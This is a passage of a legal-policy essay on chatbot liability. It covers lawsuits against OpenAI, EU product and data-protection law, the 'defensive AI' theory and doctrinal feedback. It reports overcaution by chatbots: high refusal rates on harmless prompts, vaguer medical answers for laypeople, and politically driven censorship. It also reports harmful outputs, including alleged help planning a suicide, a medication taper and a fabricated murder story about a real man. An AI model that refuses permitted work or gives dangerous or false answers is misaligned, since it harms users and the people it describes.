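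The rulings so far are procedural or temporary. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Seeborg decided only that the suit could run alongside a similar one in state court, not whether OpenAI was liable. On the same day, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order did not require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers other users.

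Some plaintiffs want developers to act on what they learn from conversations. Seven suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and never told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Monitoring conversations creates evidence of what a company knew, as with Anthropic's copyright safeguards.

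Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Unlike a product liability claim, a false advertising claim doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI could also reduce the risk of such claims by promising less about safety, without changing any of the chatbot's answers.

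### What changed, and when

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | On the day of the Raine suit, OpenAI publishes plans for better blocking and easier access to emergency services |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls and announces stricter rules for teenagers |
| 29 October 2025 | OpenAI's new usage terms restrict tailored legal and medical advice |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for users under 18 |
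| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI adds under-18 principles to its Model Spec and begins to introduce age prediction |

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: put their safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage real-world support, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what they can expect. The model should take extra care over self-harm, romantic role-play, explicit content, dangerous activities, eating disorders and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. It should urge the teenager to contact emergency or crisis services if there is an imminent risk.

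OpenAI attributes the principles to developmental science and expert advice, including comments from the American Psychological Association, and doesn't mention lawsuits. Their release less than four months after the *Raine* suit suggests that the case contributed. But politicians were pressing for the same things. On 13 October 2025 California's governor signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have suicide-prevention protocols and to remind children to take breaks. New York also requires crisis protocols. Where such a statute applies, a company that keeps its crisis response is obeying the law, so this isn't lock-in, even if a lawsuit prompted the change.

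Some of OpenAI's rules go further than those statutes. In September 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers even in creative writing, though it could help an adult write a story about it. When the age-prediction system is unsure of someone's age, it applies the under-18 version, and adults have to prove their age to get the adult one. A novelist whom the system mistakes for a teenager could therefore be refused help that OpenAI intended to allow adults.

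When a danger is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people who are safe than people at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Suppose a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would find about 1.1 million people at risk and flag about 8 million who weren't. The harm to those 8 million would depend mostly on what the chatbot did next. Showing them a helpline number would do little harm, but ending their conversations would be over-refusal on a large scale.

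Some of the new caution was also meant to be temporary. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* notes that when Altman announced the plan for erotica in October 2025, he also promised to relax most of the restrictions OpenAI had added after Adam Raine's death. This is weak evidence against lock-in, because the promise doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed them.

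OpenAI's October 2025 usage terms forbid people to use ChatGPT for personalised advice that requires a professional licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional takes part. ChatGPT still drafted contracts afterwards, and OpenAI said that the model's behaviour had not changed, although some lawyers had celebrated the terms as a ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). The company didn't explain its intent. A lawyer interviewed for the article thought it wanted to shift responsibility to users, and another doubted that this would be enough. If ChatGPT is a product, the terms will probably offer little protection in injury cases, because American courts generally don't let the seller of a new product disclaim liability for physical harm.

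### The European directive

The EU has gone further in settling whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court must consider the needs of the product's intended users, so a chatbot aimed at teenagers would have to be safe for teenagers. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.

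The directive also helps claimants who don't know how a complex system works. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. Compulsory disclosure is already familiar to American plaintiffs, but it is a considerable change in much of Europe.

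The directive does not clearly overturn the European equivalent of *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper once advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's introductory notes likewise state that information is not a product. No court has yet decided whether a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine dose is information, as the company will argue, or the output of defective software, as the patient will argue.

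| | US state law | EU directive | AI LEAD Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Disputed | Software is, but information is not | Yes, for claims under the Act |
| Who must prove the point about a safer design? | Usually the claimant; in California the maker must justify its design | Nobody has to, though a safer design can be evidence | The developer |
| Free open-source software | No general exemption | Exempt if supplied outside a business | No exemption that satisfies Public Knowledge |

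Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, objects that the bill would expose small teams to claims over uses of their models that they couldn't control. Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, would forbid companies to provide AI companions to minors. Public Knowledge thinks the bill defines "AI companion" broadly enough to shut minors out of chatbots generally. If so, companies would have to turn minors away entirely instead of making uncertain decisions about which individual answers to give them.

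Britain, which has left the EU, still applies a 1987 statute based on the old directive. It is unclear whether the statute covers software on its own.

### Closing off subjects or fixing known dangers

Tone expects broad liability to remove some of the most useful answers first: help identifying a cavity, choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom or mending a leaky roof. Because a developer can't check every answer in advance, it would have to use blunt methods, such as blocking whole subjects.

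The plaintiffs argue that companies leave known dangers in place until ignoring them becomes expensive. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several families, accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to exploit people's vulnerabilities and keep them talking. These are allegations by one side's lawyers, but the copyright allegation in *Raine* illustrates the economic argument well. If OpenAI did build filters for song lyrics and not for conversations about suicide, the likely reason is that music publishers could claim fixed damages under a statute, while no similar statute covered suicidal teenagers.

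The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, contains both kinds of allegation. According to The San Francisco Focal, the suit alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. A developer that feared only this claim might stop its model from discussing the Stoics with teenagers, and many students would lose a good tutor. But the suit also alleges that Mathias asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, and that it later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. Preventing that would barely affect other users. The danger that Tone describes comes mainly from the first claim, and a court could reject that claim while allowing the second.

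Tone would resist even the second in many cases, comparing a chatbot's advice to a stranger's. In 1959 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a man owed no duty to a visitor he had taunted into jumping into a water-filled trench, where the visitor drowned. The comparison suits a question about a roof but is much less apt for a child's months of daily conversation with a chatbot, particularly because the Pennsylvania court was describing an adult in full possession of his faculties.

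Companies' responses so far partly support both sides. Character.AI closed its main service to minors, the kind of blunt response Tone predicts. ChatGPT still answers adults' legal and medical questions, despite nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers, by one count that Tone cites. Most of OpenAI's announced changes concern teenagers and people in crisis, the groups the plaintiffs say are in danger. This restraint may be because nobody has yet won a suit. A large verdict over ordinary medical advice would be a much harder test of whether companies will keep answering such questions.

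### Liability for saying too little

Gringras, a researcher at Harvard's school of public health, argues that cautious answers can themselves be unlawful. His example is a woman who tells a chatbot that she has persistent headaches, trouble with her peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. These symptoms suggest a pituitary tumour and call for an urgent scan. The chatbot replies that headaches are common and screens strain the eyes, and that she might see a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the chatbot names the tumour and recommends the scan. Gringras reports this pattern from IatroBench, his own test of six models, and calls it "defensive AI", after defensive medicine.

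American law normally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. Gringras relies on an exception in section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow. Someone who chooses to provide a service they should recognise as necessary for another person's safety must do it with reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increased the risk, or if the person was hurt through relying on them.

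One of Gringras's precedents involves a woman who fell ill in a New York department store. The staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store owed her no medical care, but by taking her out of sight it kept anyone else from helping her. Gringras thinks a chatbot does something similar when it reassures a worried person, who then stops looking for a doctor.

Critics could object that this would make every encyclopedia liable for the facts it leaves out. Gringras answers that the duty extends only to the service a defendant took on, a rule he draws from *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), and that writing someone a personal assessment is different from returning a list of links. The defendants in *Bell*, parents who had allegedly promised to stop teenagers from drinking at a party, won the case, and the rule would help developers too. A company that offered only general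 information and kept its model from discussing anyone's own symptoms would have taken on only a narrow duty. Courts that follow *Winter* might also find no duty, although Gringras has the reasonable reply that the publisher in that case had not written the book.

His theory also does less for candour than he hopes, as the possible replies to the woman show.

| Reply | Probable effect | Exposure under section 323 |
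|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss medical symptoms" | She stays worried and may see a doctor | Low |
| "Headaches are common; try less screen time" | She feels reassured and waits | High |
| "These symptoms together need a doctor this week" | She books an appointment | Low |
| A full explanation that names the tumour and the scan | She books an appointment and knows what to ask for | Low, if the answer is accurate |

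Gringras finds silence safer than false reassurance. By the same reasoning, a developer could avoid the Section 323 duty altogether by refusing health questions, as early chatbots did. The section gives developers a reason to stop reassuring people wrongly, but hardly any reason to tell them everything the model would tell a physician.

Gringras's argument about defective design is stronger on this point. A claimant often struggles to prove that a safer design was possible, but here the same model already gives the fuller answer to doctors. The argument depends on a court accepting that the answer is a product. A negligence claim could face another obstacle in California, whose Supreme Court recently held that drugmakers have no duty to bring allegedly safer alternatives to market sooner, according to Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities*. Gringras could distinguish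 that case because the fuller answer is already on the market.

Causation is a bigger problem than Gringras allows. The woman must show that a franker answer would have changed what happened. Gringras concludes that increased risk is enough, citing *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court relaxed the usual test under section 323. But in *Hamil*, evidence of increased risk only allowed causation to go to the jury, which still had to find that the carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm.

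He also cites a Washington case about a late cancer diagnosis that cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Under the ordinary rule the family would lose, because the patient would probably have died even with prompt treatment. Washington allowed a claim for the lost 14 percentage points, so if the full loss were worth $1 million, a proportional award would be $140,000. But Florida's Supreme Court rejected this approach in 1984, and in 1991 so did an appeal court in California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are located.

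Gringras points out that the chat record would help a claimant because it preserves exactly what the chatbot wrote. A lawyer could ask the model the same question while posing as a physician and compare the answers. The comparison would be less exact than Gringras suggests, since a model's replies vary and the company may have retired the version the patient used. The record also can't show what the patient would have done with a better answer.

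No court is known to have accepted Gringras's theory. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the nearest case, in which a pastor alleges that dangerous and inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Part of his complaint is that the chatbot gave him wrong information, so he doesn't need a theory of omission to win. Another suit gives developers a reason to withhold advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. A model that refused all medical questions might have avoided both suits. But so might one that told the pastor to go to hospital and told the woman not to change her dose without consulting her doctor, and it would still be useful to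 everyone else.

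## One model under several countries' laws

A developer usually trains one model and offers it in most of the world, so an answer about a named person, a song or a medicine can be lawful for a user in Texas and unlawful for one in Munich. The developer has to decide whose law the model should follow.

### The rules side by side

Each cell of the table gives the main rule, followed by any known appeal ruling that applied it to an AI company.

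| | United States | United Kingdom | Germany and the EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | The claimant must prove fault. No appeal ruling | The claimant must prove serious harm but not fault. No appeal ruling | Courts can stop a false statement without proof of fault. One German appeal ruling, under competition law and open to further appeal | The claimant usually has to prove fault. No appeal ruling |
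| Copyright | Fair use may excuse an output. No appeal ruling on outputs | A model that stores no works is not a copy. Getty has permission to appeal | Printing memorised lyrics infringes. No appeal ruling; the EU's highest court is considering its first case | A platform can be liable for users' infringing images. One appeal ruling |
| Sexual content for adults | Lawful unless obscene. The Supreme Court set the test in 1973, but no appeal ruling covers chatbots | Mostly lawful, with age checks for image generators. No appeal ruling | Lawful behind an age check. Settled for German websites, not for chatbots | A crime to supply for profit. An appeal court upheld two developers' sentences in December 2026 |
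| Product liability | Courts disagree on whether a chatbot is a product. No appeal ruling | The statute may not cover software. No appeal ruling | Software is a product, but information is not. No appeal ruling; the new rules start on 9 December 2026 | Makers are liable for defective products, which may not include chatbots. No appeal ruling |

The Chinese copyright ruling concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In December 2024, an appeal court in Hangzhou held an image-generation platform liable for not taking reasonable steps to stop users from making and sharing models that generate images of him.

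No country is strictest in every field. Germany, for example, is stricter than China about false statements but more permissive about erotica. A model trained to satisfy every country's laws would therefore refuse more than any one country requires. In most of the table, a developer who wanted to follow the strictest rule would have to guess what it is.

### Data protection claims

Europeans can also challenge a false statement under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which doesn't fit any of the four fields. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the same law.

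Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT generated a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and gone to prison for 21 years. The story included his real home town and the correct number of sons. On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection regulator on his behalf.

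Holmen would probably have lost an American defamation suit, because he had asked the question himself and the complaint doesn't identify anyone else who saw the answer. Under the GDPR he doesn't have to prove publication, fault or damage to his reputation to get the error corrected, and a regulator investigates the complaint. The United States has no general federal law like this. California gives residents the right to have companies correct their personal data, but they can't sue a company that refuses.

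The complaint asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also suggests a fine, which for this kind of violation can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An order to fine-tune would be hard to obey, because developers have no reliable way to make a model accurate about one private person. Blocking the person's name is much easier. After an earlier complaint that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong, OpenAI reportedly said it couldn't correct the date and that a block would also hide other information about the person. A law that requires accuracy could therefore lead developers to make their models refuse instead.

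One weakness in the evidence for Holmen's case is that The Decoder could not reproduce the false story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. It pointed out that earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. noyb said that the story could be reproduced from other accounts but didn't share its evidence. In the complaint, noyb accepted that the error had become less likely since OpenAI added web search.

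The claim could also fail if an invented statement about a real person is not personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen would probably count as personal data, since it read like a news report and used his full name.

The case has moved slowly. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that country is Ireland. noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office mostly employed sales staff and had no real power over the model, but according to noyb's case page, the Irish regulator was leading the case by June 2025. The regulator was still handling the complaint in October 2026.

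The same rule saved OpenAI from a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed in November 2024 for several alleged violations, including training without a valid legal basis. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision because the Irish regulator had taken over in February 2024 (PPC Land, 2026). The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

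### Four ways to serve several countries

A developer can deal with differing national laws by training its model to the strictest rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies its Root rules to every copy of a model, wherever it runs. One Root rule protects creators' rights, and under it the model should refuse a request for the lyrics of a song still in copyright. OpenAI hasn't said that it took this rule from any particular country's law, but the rule sets a single worldwide standard.

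A worldwide refusal is simple, and users can't avoid it by hiding their location, but it also affects people in countries where the answer is legal. If only one country bans an answer, and 2% of the users who request it live there, refusing everywhere denies 49 people a lawful answer for each unlawful answer it prevents.

Trained restrictions also apply beyond the developer's own service. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's users, while a restriction in the weights remains in every downloaded copy. A Brazilian company that builds on a Chinese model may inherit refusals shaped by the Chinese government's rules.

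A company can vary a model's behaviour by location, as X did when it blocked Grok's bikini edits only where they were illegal. OpenAI has planned something similar for the United Arab Emirates. According to Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, the ordinary ChatGPT would work there much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. OpenAI was also working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, to further train an existing model into a separate version for the Emirati government.

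Local variation doesn't affect users in other countries and is easy to reverse. But the company has to track and interpret every country's law, and users can disguise where they are or trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. A government that knows a company can switch off one subject locally may also ask it to switch off another. One person who worked on the Emirati project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line.

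A developer can respond to a country's law by delaying or withdrawing its product there. Italy's regulator issued an emergency order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a security flaw had exposed the titles of some users' conversations, and OpenAI cut off access in Italy. The regulator suspended its order on 11 April on conditions that included an information campaign, and Italians got ChatGPT back at the end of the month. Until then, they couldn't get any answers from it, including the great majority that nobody objected to.

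Meta made a similar decision in 2024, when it withheld from the EU new Llama models that could interpret images, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Because Meta distributes Llama as downloadable weights, it couldn't rely on a filter that checked each user's location, so it used the licence to exclude European companies and individuals. A test of how often a model refuses requests would miss this kind of caution, because the people affected aren't licensed to use the model.

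A company can accept the risk, as OpenAI did when it continued to offer ChatGPT in Norway after Holmen's complaint, with a general warning that its output may be inaccurate. This approach has cost OpenAI little in Europe so far, because the only large fine was overturned. People like Holmen bear part of the risk, since ChatGPT can give false answers about them whether or not they use it. A favourable record under one country's law also doesn't protect a company under another's. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had collected personal data for ChatGPT without valid consent.

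### OpenAI's clause on local law

Under the "Comply with applicable laws" clause of OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, the model should follow local law where OpenAI has deployed it locally, as long as this is consistent with the company's "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights. The model should still provide safety-critical information where those principles require it. OpenAI can adjust the clause for different deployments because it is a System-level rule, whereas the Spec's ban on detailed help with illicit activities is a Root rule.

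If local law requires the model to leave something out, each affected response must include a notice of what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. The model must also identify anything it adds for legal reasons. For example, a user in a country that bans criticism of the king should learn that the answer omits such criticism because of the ban.

This disclosure duty covers only legal requirements that go beyond the Spec's own limits. If OpenAI blocked song lyrics in Germany alone, it would have to tell German users that the law was the reason. Because its rule against providing lyrics applies worldwide, the model can decline without mentioning any law. OpenAI must therefore disclose local legal restrictions but not a legal concern it has turned into a global rule, even though a global rule affects many more people.

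OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) repeats the promise for consumer products such as ChatGPT. It adds that localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". That is hard to reconcile with the Spec, which exempts legal compliance from its limits on localisation. Removing facts to satisfy a censorship law changes the balance. OpenAI only encourages business customers to follow the same principles, so a government's own version of the chatbot might carry no notices.

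Nobody seems to have published an example of such a notice or tested whether ChatGPT gives one. Albergotti reported the UAE notices as a plan, and the only localised version OpenAI named in February 2026 was a pilot for students in Estonia, adapted to the national curriculum. The absence of examples could mean that OpenAI omits very little for local legal reasons, or that it omits things without telling users. To tell which, an outsider would have to ask ChatGPT the same questions from several countries and compare the answers.

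### Do refusals follow the law or the language?

No published study seems to have compared how one model responds under several countries' laws. Researchers have instead varied the language of the question, the country it concerns or the model's country of origin.

Speakers of Hindi, Tamil and Kannada live under the same national law, so India is a useful place to test how language affects refusals. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave several models harmful prompts in English and Indian languages. In the condition meant to resemble ordinary use, Google's Gemma 3 refused 72% in English and 93% in Kannada, while Alibaba's Qwen3 refused 81% in English and 64% in Kannada. Indian law can't explain opposite results for the same prompts. Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company, refused between 77% and 82% in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, which suggests that training a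 model for these languages can make its refusals more consistent across them.

The gap can be very large in languages with little training data. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 refused all 100 prompts in English but only 7 in Somali. *SomaliBench Eval* tested small open models, but more capable models can show a similar gap on harmless prompts. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, many of which mentioned race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. The study attributes this gap to safety training that takes place mostly in English and teaches the model to react to particular English phrases.

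Swahili speakers sometimes get more refusals. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, and GPT-4o declined 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, compared with 0.44% overall. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that refusals also differ between French and German. *PowerBench* (2026) found that different models favour different languages, which again suggests that training causes the differences.

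*RefusalBench* (2026) compared 19 models and found that where a developer is based doesn't predict its caution about biology. China's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of harmless research prompts and America's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, while other models from both countries refused almost none.

Politics is the main exception. Chinese rules require AI providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu and colleagues gave ten models requests that differed only in the country where the political activity took place. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when that country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese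 censors, which found that they tolerate some criticism but act against anything that could bring crowds together.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that refusals of political content didn't differ by country. But it tested older models on separate material for each country, so the newer experiment, which changed only the setting, is the better test. Liu and colleagues can't show that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese models also differ in their training data and design. However, general caution wouldn't make a model treat the same protest differently in Beijing and abroad. The models also refused some simple criticism that posed little risk of organised protest, a form of collateral censorship that Liu and colleagues had predicted.

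A model's refusals can also differ between countries for reasons other than law or politics. In one test in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), all the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1, and they were concentrated on prompts about North Koreans. No obvious law forbids an American model from writing about North Koreans, and the two other models in the test answered.

A model trained to follow local law still has to identify which country's law applies. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models about 60 subjects such as unemployment insurance without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of replies to English questions and Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese ones. All seven showed this pattern, wherever their developers were based. A Chinese speaker in California could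 therefore get advice based on Chinese law, and if the model chose its refusals the same way, it could withhold an answer that is lawful in California. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the user's location when it matters, or state which country's rules it has assumed.

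## How early rulings, settlements and industry practice become hard to reverse

Many of the restrictions described so far rest on a threat, a settlement or the ruling of a single trial judge. A later court could remove the reason for any of them, and the developer would then be free to let its model answer. Whether the developer does depends partly on what other companies and courts have done in the meantime and partly on how it builds its next model.

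### How caution turns into law

Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, describes how copyright can expand without any legislature or court deciding to expand it, a process he calls doctrinal feedback. In his example, a documentary maker films a former factory worker singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song. Using the clip may well be fair use, but nobody can be sure, and an injunction could stop the whole film. Her insurer and distributors will also want to see permission, so she buys a licence she probably doesn't need. One film that reportedly cost $218 to make needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it.

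Those licences then affect the law, because American judges in fair use cases ask whether the use harmed the market for the original. If other people routinely pay for the same use, a judge can count the missing fee as harm. In Gibson's illustration, the first user has an 80% chance of winning a fair use case but pays for a licence anyway. Others do the same, and by the third year there is an active market in licences. In the fourth year, a user who won't pay has only about a 20% chance of winning. Similar uses that were once safer now look doubtful, and people start buying licences for those too.

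Gibson (2020), in *Rights Accretion Redux*, concedes that he had overemphasised users' dislike of risk, since someone who cared only about average costs would often buy a licence too. Suppose a licence costs $100,000, defending a lawsuit costs $500,000, and losing it costs another $1 million. A user with an 80% chance of winning would face an average cost of $700,000 if sued, so the licence is cheaper unless the chance of being sued is below one in seven. Gibson says he advises his own consulting clients to buy licences even when he is fairly confident they would win.

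He had also doubted that users could organise to resist, and was glad that documentary makers proved him wrong. They published a code of fair use practice in 2005 and got their insurers to accept it.

### The market for training licences

Since 2023 AI companies have bought licences to train on news archives and other collections, while arguing in court that they don't need them. If Gibson is right, each deal weakens that argument. In *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*, Kaufman (2025) argues that training generally requires the author's consent. He works for the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences for publishers, so he has an interest in the answer. He quotes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, who suggests that fair use may depend on whether there is a market for training data and says one already exists, notably for news.

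American authorities disagree about whether this market counts. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries of court decisions. He held that harm to a potential market for training data was enough, even if the competitor had not used the summaries that way. Ross appealed. In May the US Copyright Office, whose views don't bind the courts, said the market factor will weigh against unlicensed training where licences are available, but may favour the developer where licences are impractical to obtain. Under that approach, AI companies weaken their fair use defence as they buy more licences.

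A month later, both judges in the California book cases refused to count lost licence fees for AI training. In *Bartz*, Alsup wrote that copyright law doesn't entitle authors to the market for those licences. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria thought that counting the fees would be circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law already requires a licence. This reasoning interrupts the loop Gibson describes at its final step. But it comes from two trial judges, and Anthropic's settlement ended *Bartz* before an appeal court could review it.

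Judges in New York, where The New York Times and other publishers have sued OpenAI, must follow the decisions of their appeal court. In 1994 that court counted as harm to the publishers the fees Texaco could have paid, through the Copyright Clearance Center, to photocopy journal articles for its researchers. In 2006 it held that an owner can't block a transformative use merely by selling licences for it. The effect of training licences on these cases may therefore depend on whether the judges consider training transformative.

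Gibson proposes that judges ask why people bought the licences. Patent courts already give a licence less weight when the fee is suspiciously low or the buyer received something besides permission. Kaufman reports that AI companies want material that isn't available online, because training on the same data as their competitors gives them no advantage. A company that pays for a private archive is buying access and would have to pay even if the law clearly allowed the training, so the deal is poor evidence that training requires permission.

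Training licences don't in themselves make a model refuse anything. Licences for outputs, like the one Disney agreed to grant for Sora before OpenAI closed the app, would affect refusals more directly. If studios regularly sold them, a judge could treat an unlicensed picture of a character as a lost sale, and refusing would then be safer even for some uses that are fair today. No court is known to have reasoned this way about a chatbot, and the 2006 decision would give parodies some protection.

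### Companies that take the risk

Many companies take more legal risk than the cautious documentary maker. Asay (2019), in *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law*, argues that start-ups often accept serious legal risks to pursue a new product, and that large companies sometimes do so when the reward is big enough. When owners sue them, courts can clarify the law, which may offset the effect of needless licences. AI training fits this account well. Anthropic and Meta trained on copyrighted books without asking the authors, which led to *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

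AI companies have taken fewer legal risks with outputs than with training. Anthropic is still fighting for the right to train on song lyrics, but it agreed to a court order requiring it to keep its safeguards against printing them. This is probably because training on a huge collection improves the whole product, while printing one song earns very little. The risk-takers Asay describes will therefore probably do more to clarify the law on training than the law on outputs, since few companies would pay for years of litigation to establish that a chatbot may quote lyrics.

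Unlicensed copying could also weaken copyright. Moldawer (2026), in *The Time Is Out of Joint*, argues that generative AI is driving copyright into "desuetude", in which a law loses its force because nobody has enforced it for a long time. Moldawer acknowledges that English and American law don't, on their face, recognise this doctrine. Music publishers are also still asserting their rights, with a demand for $3 billion. But Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, notes that custom can also lower a legal standard if most people do less than the law expects and their practice feeds back into the law.

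### Common practice as the standard of care

That article applies doctrinal feedback to negligence. A doctor is nearly certain a swollen lymph node is only infected, but orders an ultrasound in case a jury later disagrees. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes part of ordinary care, and a doctor who omits it may be negligent. A doctor who wants a margin of safety must then order a biopsy too. Gibson's main case study is electronic fetal monitoring, which became routine in American hospitals although trials found it led to more caesareans without preventing infant deaths or cerebral palsy.

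American courts defer to custom much more in medical cases than in other negligence cases. The classic authority for the rule in those other cases is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about coal barges that sank in a storm. The tugs towing them had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts. According to Whitney's extract from the opinion, only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others relied on sets that belonged to the crew. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must have the last word on what care requires.

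The modern rule is similar. Following custom is evidence that someone was not negligent, but it doesn't rule out a finding that they were. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is likewise only evidence of negligence. Open Casebook quotes this rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a newer edition of the summary that Gringras relies on.

If every large chatbot except one blocked a person's name after a complaint about a false statement, a claimant could cite the others' practice as evidence that the remaining developer was careless. That developer could reply that correcting the statement was enough, and a court could agree. Hand's rule also means that an evasive answer isn't legally safe just because every chatbot gives it. If they all evaded questions about chest pain, a court that accepted a duty to answer carefully could find the whole industry negligent.

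Some language in *Walters* is closer to the medical approach. Judge Cason looked for evidence of what a reasonable publisher would do with the skill "normally exercised by members of its profession". If other courts measure developers against their profession, common safeguards could become the legal minimum. But the decision only weakly supports such a standard, because Walters offered no evidence of one. OpenAI's own expert described the company's precautions as "industry-leading", and the judge used that description only to decide actual malice.

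Goldman expects later cases to involve expensive arguments over how to define the industry and whether a developer should have adopted newer methods. He also warns that smaller companies may lack the resources to match OpenAI's precautions. A standard based on *Walters* could require better warnings and more work on accuracy without requiring more refusals.

The rules of evidence make it riskier to remove a safeguard than to add one. American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to a safeguard that the company added after the injury. No similar rule protects a company that removed a safeguard before the injury, so the Raines can cite OpenAI's 2024 decision to relax its rule on self-harm.

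### Settlements and chosen cases

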